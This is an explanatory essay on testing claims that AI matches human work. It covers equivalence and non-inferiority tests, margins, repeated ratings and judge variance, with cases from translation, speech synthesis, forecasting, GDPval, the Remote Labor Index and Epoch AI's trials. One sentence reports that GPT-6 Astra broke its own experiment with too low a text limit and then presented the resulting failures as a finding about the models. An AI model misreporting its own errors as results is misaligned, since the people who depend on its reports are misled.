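In an equivalence test, the tester fixes a margin, the largest difference that would still count as parity, before seeing any data. The test then assumes that the difference is larger than the margin, and the tester concludes parity only if the data reject that assumption. A study that is too small will therefore fail to show parity instead of showing it by default.

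The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a human lead as large as the margin and the other to rule out a machine lead that large. The tester may claim parity only if both succeed at the 0.05 level. Drug regulators use this procedure for generic medicines, because a copy should deliver neither much less nor much more of the active substance than the original.

A quicker way to get the same answer is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check whether all of it lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than the more familiar 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% risk of error at its own end.

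The sentence data from Läubli and colleagues' 2018 experiment make a good example, since their result for adequacy looked like a confirmation of Microsoft's tie. Leaving out the ties, the judges preferred the human translation in 86 of 189 comparisons, or 45.5%. The standard error, which measures how far such a percentage typically strays from the true one by chance, is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.455 × 0.545 / 189) = 0.036

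The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors in each direction, from about 39.5% to 51.5%. If the margin is 10 percentage points on either side of an even split, a true human share from 40% to 60% counts as parity. The lower end of the interval falls just outside that range, so the data don't establish parity. They easily rule out a true human share of 60% or more, but not one of 40% or less (p is about 0.06), so these judges may have preferred the machine by more than the margin allows.

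| What the judges assessed | Human wins among decided comparisons | Human share | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 86 of 189 | 45.5% | 39.5% to 51.5% |
| Adequacy, whole articles | 104 of 178 | 58.4% | 52.4% to 64.5% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 106 of 172 | 61.6% | 55.5% to 67.7% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 99 of 143 | 69.2% | 62.9% to 75.6% |

None of the four results shows parity within 10 points, though a significance test had found "no difference" in the first row.

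That row fails the equivalence test so narrowly that a small change in the analysis would reverse the result. If each of the judges' 19 ties counts as half a win for each side, the human share becomes 45.9%, with an interval from 40.5% to 51.3%, and the row passes. It also passes if the analysis includes the two judges whose sentence judgements Läubli and colleagues discarded, because the human translation then wins 184 of 363 comparisons. Läubli and colleagues reported that counting ties as half wins made no difference to their significance levels, but it does change the result of an equivalence test on the same data. The tester therefore has to decide in advance how to treat ties and when to exclude judges, as well as what margin to use.

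A larger test would have made these choices less important. If the human and machine translations really are equally good, the number of independent comparisons needed for a power of 0.8 is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / d²

Here d is the margin as a proportion. The value 1.645 comes from the 5% risk in each one-sided test, and 1.282 comes from splitting the 20% risk of missing true parity between the two sides. A margin of 10 points requires about 214 comparisons, 5 points about 857, and 2 points more than 5,300.

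These numbers assume an exact tie. If judges truly preferred the human translation 53% of the time, the difference would still be within a 5-point margin, but showing this would take about 3,850 comparisons because 53% is close to the margin's boundary.

### Choosing the margin, and when only one side matters

A ten-point margin is generous because it would let a tester declare parity when people win 60% of comparisons. A five-point margin would let people win 55%, which may be acceptable for internal memos but perhaps not for a publisher whose readers choose between competing translations. The margin should depend on how much a difference would harm the people who rely on the claim.

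The difference between two human professionals can be too large to use as the margin, even if a machine within that range is no worse than another translator. When Läubli and colleagues compared two professional translations for adequacy, the better one won 70% of the decided comparisons, 20 points above an even split. With a margin of 20 points, a machine could lose badly to a good translator and still reach "human parity" merely because a worse translator exists.

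A margin chosen after seeing the results can't support a claim of parity, because it can be chosen to fit them. Anyone who saw the interval of 39.5% to 51.5% could pick a margin of 11 points and claim parity on the sentence data.

Often the user doesn't mind if the machine is better. A company deciding whether to replace its translation service, for example, only needs to know that the machine isn't appreciably worse. A non-inferiority test is enough for this. It is the half of the equivalence test that rules out a human lead larger than the margin, and it needs fewer comparisons, about 155 for a margin of 10 points and 619 for a margin of 5 points if the two are truly equal.

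Läubli's sentence data pass this test for adequacy, even with a margin of 2 points, because the interval for the human share ends at 51.5%. The same system fails in the other three rows of the table, even with a margin of 10 points. Assuming the comparisons are independent, Microsoft could have claimed from the sentence data that the machine's single sentences convey the meaning no worse than the human translator's, but not that it translates news as well as a person.

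A claim that nobody can tell machine from human needs an equivalence test, not a non-inferiority test. Jones and Bergen's interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games, so it would easily pass a non-inferiority test but fail an equivalence test.

### Many ratings of few items

All these calculations treat the comparisons as independent, but they seldom are. For instance, Microsoft's 828 ratings of Combo-6 on text originally written in Chinese consist of nine ratings for each of 92 sentences, and ratings of the same sentence tend to be similar.

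Statisticians convert such data into an effective sample size, the number of independent ratings that would give the same precision:

effective sample = N / (1 + (m − 1) r)

N is the total number of ratings, m the number per item, and r the correlation between two ratings of the same item. Microsoft's announcement didn't rely on a stated value of r, so the table shows the result for several assumed ones.

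| Assumed correlation r | Effective sample from 828 ratings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 828 |
| 0.1 | 460 |
| 0.3 | 244 |
| 0.5 | 166 |
| 1 | 92 |

With r at 0.3, the ratings carry as much information as about 244 independent ones, and treating them as 828 independent ratings gives a margin of error a little over half as wide as it should be. Collecting more ratings of the same sentences would hardly help, because the effective sample could never exceed 92 / 0.3, or about 307, however many judges took part. Under the same assumption, the 27,000 answers that Deezer's listeners gave about three tracks are equivalent to ten independent answers.

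Graham and colleagues recommend reporting both the number of distinct translations and the number of ratings, and using the number of translations as the sample size. This works well if the analyst first averages the ratings of each translation and then analyses the averages. To compare human and machine versions of the same sentence, the analyst should average the differences between their scores for each sentence, and r should describe how strongly judges agree about that difference.

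Treating repeated ratings as independent makes confidence intervals too narrow. An ordinary significance test then becomes more likely to find a difference, which works against a parity claim. In an equivalence test, however, the error favours parity, because a narrower interval fits inside the margin more easily. Teams that use equivalence tests therefore have to be more careful about repeated ratings than teams that treat "no significant difference" as parity.

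### Judges differ too

Judges are a second source of variation, because each brings the same tastes to every item.

Suppose the newspaper editor wants to know whether readers score the program's summaries as highly as the reporters', within a margin of 3 points out of 100. Each reader scores both summaries of a meeting, and the editor takes the difference. The uncertainty in the average difference has three parts:

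variance = (spread across meetings)² / meetings + (spread across readers)² / readers + (remaining spread)² / comparisons

Suppose the standard deviations are 10 points across meetings, 5 across readers and 20 for everything else. The editor can collect at most 1,500 comparisons, covering 300 meetings.

| Readers | Meetings read by each | Standard error | 90% interval around an observed tie |
|---|---|---|---|
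| 5 | 300 | 2.4 | −3.9 to 3.9 |
| 50 | 30 | 1.0 | −1.7 to 1.7 |

Both plans use the same number of comparisons, but only the one with 50 readers can show parity. With five readers, the interval would still extend beyond 3 points even if they covered every council meeting ever held, because adding meetings does not reduce the differences among readers.

In practice the spreads are unknown, and researchers estimate them together with the average difference in a mixed model. For the editor's data it would look like this:

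score = average + a + b + M × (β + c + d) + error

M is 1 for the program's summary and 0 for the reporter's, so β is the average difference in score between them, which has to lie within the margin. The term a accounts for some meetings producing higher-scoring summaries than others, and b accounts for some readers being more generous. The term c accounts for the program doing unusually well on certain meetings, and d accounts for certain readers particularly liking its style. A model with a and b but not c and d will correct for easy meetings and generous readers but understate the uncertainty in β.

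The correction can be large, as it was for Figueiredo and colleagues' pairs of songs. But a mixed model can't make up for having very few judges, because ratings from two people provide almost no information about how much judges vary in general.

Small studies also need suitable methods for calculating intervals. Arawjo's simulations led him to warn against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 items. This popular method estimates uncertainty by resampling the data.

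### The same standard for the critics

Critics of parity claims can also misuse significance tests. Läubli and colleagues concluded that context makes judges favour the human version more, because the preference for it was significant for whole articles but not for single sentences. But a significant result and a non-significant one may differ only slightly. If the human version had won 57.4% of comparisons in one condition and 57.2% in the other, the first result could be significant at the 0.05 level and the second not.

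Supporting the critics' conclusion requires testing the difference between the article and sentence results. The human translation won 104 of 178 decided comparisons for articles and 86 of 189 for sentences, a difference of 12.9 percentage points. The standard error is 5.2 points, so the difference is about 2.5 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.013). This appears to support their conclusion.

Repeated ratings of the same articles weaken this evidence. Four people made the 200 judgements of articles. According to the 2020 account of the experiment, two judges rated each article, while the 2018 paper reads as though all four rated the same 50 articles. If the correlation between judges is 0.3, roughly in line with the agreement that Läubli and colleagues measured, the 178 decided comparisons provide as much information as about 137 independent ones with two judges per article, or about 94 with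 four. The p-value for the article result alone then rises from below 0.03 to about 0.05 with two judges or 0.10 with four.

The comparison also uses four judges for articles but only two for sentences. Using only those two judges in both conditions gives a difference of 12 points, but with fewer judgements, the p-value is about 0.06. Restoring the discarded sentence ratings and using all four judges in both conditions reduces the difference to 8 points, with a p-value of about 0.09.

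The experiment suggests that context matters but doesn't quite establish it. Names change within the machine-translated articles, which is still a good reason to believe in the effect. The case against Microsoft's claim doesn't depend on this effect, given the larger re-run by Graham and colleagues.

Small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate the size of the difference. With 178 decided comparisons, the human translation had to win at least 103, or 57.9%, for a significant result. If its true share were 55%, every significant result in its favour would overstate its lead. The 58.4% in the article test may therefore be too high even if the human translation is better.

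### Speech that was "close to zero"

Tan and colleagues judged that the older speech system VITS had not reached human level, but declared that their own system, NaturalSpeech, had. In side-by-side comparisons with recordings of a human reader, NaturalSpeech scored −0.01, with a p-value of 0.69. In separate ratings, it averaged 4.56 and the recordings 4.58, with a p-value of 0.71.

Tan and colleagues never said how close to zero the average difference had to be, and they gave no interval for the −0.01.

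The other systems in the study, each tested the same way with 50 sentences and 20 judges, allow a rough estimate of the interval. VITS trailed the recordings by 0.19 points with a p-value of 0.0003, which implies a standard error of about 0.05. The results for three other systems imply about 0.03. The 90% interval for NaturalSpeech would then run from about −0.06 to 0.04 with the smaller standard error and from about −0.10 to 0.08 with the larger one.

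Whether this interval is narrow enough depends on the margin, which other results in the same paper can help set. Tan and colleagues removed components of NaturalSpeech one at a time and had judges compare each reduced version with the full system. Removing one component lowered the score by 0.06 points, and removing others lowered it by 0.09 or 0.12. They took each loss as proof that the component was worth having. If a loss of 0.06 is large enough to justify a component, the margin for human parity should be smaller than 0.06, and the interval extends beyond such a margin.

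The true interval is probably wider still, because the 1,000 comparisons cover only 50 sentences. If different judges' ratings of the same sentence have a correlation of just 0.1, the effective sample size is about 345 comparisons and the interval is 1.7 times as wide.

The choice of human recordings changed the result by more than the gap the test was meant to measure. Tan and colleagues let the judges exclude some recordings that had an odd rhythm. With those recordings included, NaturalSpeech scored 0.09 points better than the human reader. Excluding them was the stricter choice because it made the human reader harder to match, but the resulting −0.01 depends as much on the selection of recordings as on the system.

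There is nevertheless some indirect evidence that NaturalSpeech came very close. Judges compared four older systems with the recordings and, separately, with NaturalSpeech:

| Older system | Score against recordings | Score against NaturalSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| FastSpeech 2 | −0.30 | −0.33 |
| Glow-TTS | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| Grad-TTS | −0.23 | −0.24 |
| VITS | −0.19 | −0.20 |

Each older system lost to NaturalSpeech by slightly more than it lost to the human recordings. If NaturalSpeech had been clearly worse than the recordings, the older systems should have done better against it. These comparisons have the same weaknesses as the main one, and they cover only single sentences by one reader. Within those limits, the parity claim may well be true, but it is plausible because of these comparisons rather than the non-significant p-value.

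### Forecasting bots and professional forecasters

The old rule is still in use. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, and called several systems "statistically indistinguishable" from them in accuracy. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI; 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI; and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

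A p-value of 0.14 means that a system as accurate as the superforecasters would do this badly or worse only about one time in seven. That is mild evidence against parity, but under the old rule it counted as evidence for parity. The case for Cassi's system is stronger, partly because the system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the statistical extrapolation linking those predictions to newer questions becomes less reliable over time.

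Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has been more careful with a similar comparison. It regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a score of −0.26 points per question for the bots, with a p-value of 0.935, compared with a score of −1.25 in the spring.

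The summer result is weaker evidence for parity than the spring result, even though its gap is smaller and its p-value is almost 1, because it is less precise. A gap of 0.26 with a p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, while the interval that Metaculus published for the spring implies about 1.8.

| Tournament | Bots' score | Two-sided p-value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
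| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 0.49 | −4.3 to 1.8 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.935 | about −5.5 to 5.0 |

With a margin of 5 points, one-fourth of the professionals' lead in the second quarter of 2025, the spring result shows parity and the summer result narrowly fails to show it. A high p-value can come from a small gap or a noisy test, and readers need the interval to tell which.

Earlier tournaments show why a non-significant result should not be taken for a tie. In the last quarter of 2024, the bots scored −8.9 and the professionals' lead was not significant, so the bots had reached human parity under the 2018 definition. They lost the next two tournaments by 17.7 and 20.0 points, both significant. These later losses don't prove that the bots were equally far behind in 2024, but nobody could have ruled that out.

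The title of Wilson's post, "Pros Beat Bots", makes the opposite mistake. The pros did score higher in this tournament, but Wilson adds in the summary that the evidence doesn't confirm a real lead. Metaculus wrote that the spring result "should not be confused with a tie".

Even the spring result supports parity only on Metaculus's average score. The professionals did better on 64% of the 99 questions, but the bots' wins were often larger, so the average difference was close to zero. If no questions were tied, a test that counted wins would find a significant human lead, with a p-value of about 0.01. Either team would suit someone who needs good forecasts on average, but the professionals are still the better choice for getting the better forecast on a given question.

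## From matching single outputs to matching human work

Suppose the newspaper editor runs a large equivalence test, and readers score the program's summaries as highly as the reporters'. She could still be wrong to replace the reporters. Reporters also hear about meetings that nobody announced, and they phone a councillor when a figure looks odd. The program may write a good summary nearly every time and a disastrous one twice a year. If every newspaper in the county buys it, their readers may all get much the same article. Her test can't measure any of this, because each judge compared two finished summaries of one meeting.

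### Professional tasks and whole jobs

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with professionals in 44 occupations. These occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, and were chosen because they pay large total wages and consist mostly of digital work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. An expert needs about seven hours to complete a task.

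For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared unlabeled work from the expert and the models. A single comparison took more than an hour. The blinding was imperfect because the work from xAI's Grok sometimes included its name. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as or better than the expert's.

That looks like near parity, because we expect two equal competitors to score 50%. But this measure counts a tie as a success for the model, and the human expert could claim the same tie. If a share t of comparisons are ties and the two sides are equally good, each side wins half of the rest, so each wins or ties

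(1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2

of the time. With 12% ties, parity is 56%. A model that scored exactly 50% would have won 38% of comparisons and lost 50%. Claude lost 52.4% whatever the number of ties, and with 12% ties it would have won only 35.6%. Counting each tie as half a win keeps parity at 50%, and on that scale Claude would have scored 41.6%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 later reached 74.1%. If this figure also counts ties as successes, the model would only be level with the experts if almost half of all comparisons (48%) were ties. It was therefore very probably ahead of them on these tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, promises "Professional outputs that match industry standards".

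But an occupation includes more than the tasks that fit this format. Patwardhan and colleagues left out physical work and anything that depends on talking to other people, private data, specialised company software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. They also gave the models full instructions. GPT-5 did worse when they cut the instructions to 42% of their length, so that it had to find the relevant data and choose an approach for itself. Working out what a client or a manager wants is a large part of many jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who writes about using AI at work, calls Anthropic's model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He adds that this definition excludes most actual jobs.

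The choice of occupations is also disputed. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that selecting fields by their share of the economy is a mistake because AI's effects are so uneven. Their rival benchmark concentrates on fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance. This makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but results from those fields would be even weaker evidence about work in general.

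Even on the tasks it covers, a good score saves less labour than one might expect, because somebody has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time per task as

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

GDPval calculates the expected time for a task as M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the model's working time, R is the time an expert needs to review the result, w is the model's win rate, and H is the time the expert needs to do the task alone. The formula assumes that the expert starts again whenever the model's work isn't good enough. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as an expert, but reviewing its work took 109 minutes on average, doing the task alone took 404, and its win rate was 39%. The whole procedure was therefore only 1.12 times as fast as the expert working alone. With GPT-4o, whose win rate was 12.5%, it was slower.

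### Work that a client or an employer would accept

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on whole projects. They bought most of their 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, who handed over the client's brief, the input files and the work they had delivered. The projects include architecture, game development, video and data analysis. The freelancers took 29 hours per project on average, though half the projects took less than 11.5. Evaluators compared an agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned work. In 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects.

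Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Part of the increase may come from better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps.

A score of 15.8% is far from 100%, but nobody knows what a second freelancer would score. Evaluators would surely reject some human work if they compared it with another freelancer's successful version of the same project. The freelancers also supplied samples of their past work and had no reason to pick their worst. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliable judging when almost everything fails. Two evaluators who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree on about 95% of them.

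Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, graded models on its own staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored each result by the share it met of the requirements that apply to an employee. The highest-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low text limit for the models it was testing that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

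A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included newer models from both companies, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

| Test | Work | What the graders decided | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 specified tasks, about 7 hours each | Whether the model's work was better than, equal to or worse than an expert's | 47.6% wins or ties in 2025, later 74.1% |
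| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, about 29 hours each | Whether a client would accept it in place of the freelancer's work | 2.5% in 2025, later 15.8% |
| Epoch AI | The group's own regular work | What share of an employee's requirements it met | 65% of requirements in October 2026, below the employee standard |

A stricter standard explains little of the difference between the first two rows. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the cases that GPT-5 had lost. These experts judged about 48% of the losing work acceptable but weaker than the human's, and they preferred the model's work in another 23% of the cases. If everything GPT-5 won or tied was also usable, about 80% of its work on GDPval was usable. No agent that Mazeika and colleagues tested in the same year exceeded 2.5%.

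So most of the difference probably comes from the work itself. Freelance projects take longer and often require a building plan, an animation or some other product that a model can't make by writing text. Within GDPval too, models won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks grew longer. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as a test of activities that many professions share, such as writing and web search. They read it as showing how much AI can help professionals, not whether it can take over a project.

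Epoch's result depends on the difference between partial credit and a finished job. If a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it meets all ten only about one time in 74 (0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.0135). A model can therefore do most of what an employee does and still produce work that a manager has to send back, though an employee's first draft may go back too. Epoch's selection also makes models look somewhat worse than it should, because removing solved tasks leaves mostly unsolved ones. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task after Fable 5.1 had learned to do it acceptably most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates the chart-making.

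### Good averages and occasional failures

The same multiplication makes small error rates matter when a model repeats a simple task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 136 groups of four closely related questions, and 18 models answered every question six times.

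Kelly and colleagues used the six answers to calculate how often a model is right on a single try and how often it would be right on four tries in a row. A model with five right answers out of six scores 83% on a single try, but four answers drawn at random from its six are all right only one time in three. Their strictest measure requires four right answers to each of the four related questions, or 16 in all.

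| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers right | All 16 right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The last column is the single-try score raised to the 16th power. The models do much better than this because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Intermittent errors are harder to manage at work. If a program always misreads a certain form, staff will soon notice and process that form themselves, but an occasional misreading can occur on a form that the program handled correctly the day before.

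Kelly and colleagues use the term "reliability gap" for the difference between what a model can do at least once and what it does every time. This gap doesn't show that people are more reliable. Four people answered one question from each group, and 90.8% of their answers were right. The best models scored higher on a single try, even though the selection of questions favoured people. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had failed, and dropped those that fewer than three of the four people had solved. Before they dropped those questions, people were right 80.3% of the time.

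Nobody asked the people to answer 16 times. If their mistakes were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since human errors cluster too, but we can't tell from the data whether it is above 92%.

People and the models made different kinds of mistakes. People did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on pictures, whereas the models did best on mathematics and worst on pictures. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Offices design their checks around human mistakes, so if a program replaces a person of equal average accuracy, those checks may miss its mistakes. For example, a supervisor who re-adds a column of figures may not think to recount the boxes in a photograph.

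Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do, and comparing averages can hide this entirely. Suppose a hospital compares 100 leaflets translated by a person with the same leaflets translated by a program. The person makes one minor error in each of 50 leaflets, none of which could endanger a patient. The program makes no errors in 98, but in each of the other two it garbles the sentence about the dose, which could lead to a patient being poisoned. Under the MQM scheme, the person loses 50 points for the minor errors and the program loses 50 for the two garbled segments, so the averages are identical. In pairwise comparisons, the program would look far better, with about 49 wins, 49 ties and two losses.

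In GDPval, experts who re-examined GPT-5's losses called roughly 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so that is nearly 2% of everything it produced. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of savings leave out the cost of such mistakes. They didn't have the human professionals' work rated this way, so it is unclear whether GPT-5's work was more dangerous than theirs.

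Detecting rare errors requires large tests. If a tester checks n independent pieces of work and finds no catastrophic errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 220 tasks, that is 1.4%. At that rate, a company that prepares 1,000 documents a month would send out about 14 with catastrophic errors.

### One output and a thousand outputs

Judges who each compare one human story with one machine story can't notice that the machine produces much the same story every time. Suppose a program has a single excellent plot and reuses it 100 times with new names. One hundred judges each compare one copy with a different human story, and 60 prefer the program's. A program that had written 100 different stories of the same quality would get the same result, because each judge sees only two stories.

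In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) studied both individual stories and the collection as a whole. They asked people to write short stories and let some of them get ideas from a language model. Other people then rated individual stories. The released data contain 3,519 evaluations of 293 stories by 600 readers. Stories by writers with access to the AI's ideas scored higher for creativity, writing and enjoyment, especially for less creative writers. But those stories were also more alike than the stories people wrote without help. People wrote all the stories, so this isn't a parity test, but it shows that individual stories can improve while the collection becomes less varied.

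In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied text that models wrote by themselves. They gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. To measure similarity, they converted each answer into a list of numbers and compared the lists, with 1 for identical texts and values near 0 for unrelated ones. For the 25 models they describe in detail, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Chinese Qwen family gave identical mottos when asked for one for a page about success and wealth.

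These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers to the same request normally are. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to *different* requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, whoever writes them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the answers of 43 of the models and picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. These pairs typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs Jiang and colleagues measured exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real repetition remains, but less than the original comparison suggested.

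Counting ideas gives a clearer picture than measuring similarity. The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, where the answers appeared to fall into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues gave the request to 15 newer models, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, compared with 90.2% for the original models. The weaver, at 13.6%, came only fourth, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket, and dozens of rarer images followed. The answers were therefore heavily concentrated on one image, but did not fall neatly into two groups. If two people each asked a randomly chosen newer model for a metaphor about time, there is about a two in three chance that both would get a river. Time is an extreme case, among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

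Neither group can say whether people would be more varied than the models. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a thousand people might choose that metaphor nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants to find out, but didn't use the answers because they suspected that most came from language models. Doshi and Hauser's experiment is therefore better evidence of a loss of variety relative to people, because it compared writers who had AI help with writers who didn't. However, it covers only short stories, and none written by AI alone. A proper test would compare a set of machine outputs with an equally large set by different people, for instance by measuring the share of each set that uses its most common idea.

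Different models can make the same mistakes as well as produce the same ideas. In one of Kelly and colleagues' groups of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, though models rarely failed the other three. If a hundred offices use the same model, they may all make the same mistake, whereas a hundred human clerks would probably make different ones. Checking the model's output with a second model may not reveal the mistake.

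One can reply that most people need only one good output. Someone who wants a wedding toast loses nothing if a stranger in another city gives a similar one. For some work, sameness is even an advantage, as when a company wants the same clause in all its contracts or a hospital wants its leaflets to give the dose in the same words. In these cases, similarity across outputs does not count against a parity claim.

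The reply is weaker when the value of an output depends on what others have. A slogan is worse if it resembles a competitor's, and the fiftieth story with the same twist adds little to a magazine. Users' own choices will not solve the problem either. The University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* reports the researchers' point that each writer has an incentive to use AI because readers rate the result more highly, even though the stories as a whole may become less novel.

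Even a person who needs only one output can lose something, because a common way to get a good one is to request ten and pick the best. Suppose the quality of a model's outputs has a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of ten independent outputs will then be about 15 points better than the average. If the ten resemble each other so closely that their quality has a correlation of 0.8, the gain shrinks to about 7 points, since

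gain ≈ 1.54 × 10 × √(1 − 0.8) ≈ 7

Different prompts may recover some of the variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to play a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the researchers didn't measure whether the more unusual metaphors were any good.

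## Standards for a sound parity claim

Translation researchers have written two checklists for parity tests, and medicine has an older one for trials meant to show that a new treatment is about as good as an established one. Each covers mistakes that the others leave out.

After re-testing Microsoft's system, Läubli and colleagues made five recommendations. Testers should hire professional translators as judges, show them whole documents, ask about fluency as well as accuracy, avoid heavily editing the human translation for style, and use texts originally written in the source language. Each recommendation corrects a choice that had made the machine look better in their experiments, so the list is somewhat one-sided. For example, it includes no warning against unusually difficult texts, which would put the machine at a disadvantage. It also doesn't specify a sample size.

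The nine points by Graham and colleagues are mostly about statistics. Testers should plan enough distinct translations for a statistical power of at least 80%, use the number of translations as the sample size, and report the number of judgements separately. They should limit their conclusions to the languages, subject matter and amount of context they tested. They should also use original source texts, reliable judges, a meaningful overall score and a standard significance test.

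Neither list calls for a margin, but the medical checklist does. That checklist is the 2006 extension of CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting randomized trials, to non-inferiority and equivalence trials. ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement* page still lists the extension alongside the latest guidelines. The extension also calls for reporting whether the patients and the established treatment match those in the trials that showed the treatment works. If doctors give the old drug at too low a dose, a useless new drug will look just as good. Likewise, a mediocre machine translation will look as good as a human translation if the human translation is careless.

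| | Five recommendations | Nine-point checklist | CONSORT extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items or patients | Whole documents, original texts | Original texts, planned number of distinct translations | Comparable to those in earlier trials of the established treatment |
| Comparator | Human translation without heavy editing | No rule | Established treatment, given as in those earlier trials |
| Judges | Professional translators | High agreement, or a method with repeatable results | Statement of who was blinded |
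| Question | Accuracy and fluency | Conclusions limited to the context shown | Clearly defined main outcome |
| Decision rule | No rule | Power of 80%, standard significance test | Margin with reasons, sample size based on it, confidence interval |

None of the three covers tests in which people and models answer the same questions. Wei and colleagues published a checklist for such human baselines in 2025. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also includes items on human baselines. It asks developers who don't have one to explain why it would be inappropriate or impractical and to offer another point of reference.

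### Where the proposals conflict

Scoring whole documents makes it hard to collect a large sample. Graham and colleagues calculated that a test needed about 385 distinct items to detect a difference like the one in Microsoft's data, but the 2017 test set had only 169 articles. They compromised by having judges score sentences in their original order, with the rest of the article available.

This yields about 12 scores per article instead of one, but sentences from the same article are not independent. If their scores have a correlation of 0.1, the 12 scores are worth about 5.7 independent ones, and at 0.3 only 2.8. Document scores can also show larger differences. In English to Czech results from 2019 that Läubli and colleagues cite, the human lead in standardized scores was 24% for sentences in context and 39% for whole documents. Detecting the larger lead takes only about 38% as many items,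 so one document score was worth about 2.6 independent sentence scores. The compromise is therefore much more efficient when sentence scores are nearly independent, but hardly more efficient when their correlation is around 0.3. Judges who read the whole article anyway can give both kinds of score, as Graham's did, and the analysis should treat the article as the independent unit.

The translation checklists also differ on who should judge. Läubli and colleagues insist on professionals, while Graham and colleagues accept crowd workers if their results are repeatable. The crowd workers in Graham and colleagues' study did detect that the human translations were better. The choice of judges depends on the claim, as it does for fiction and poetry.

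People and machines should work under the same conditions, but it isn't obvious what that means. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving both the same instructions, tools and response format, and drawing the people from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample suits a claim about general human ability, but it would be a poor standard for a skill most adults lack, such as translating Chinese.

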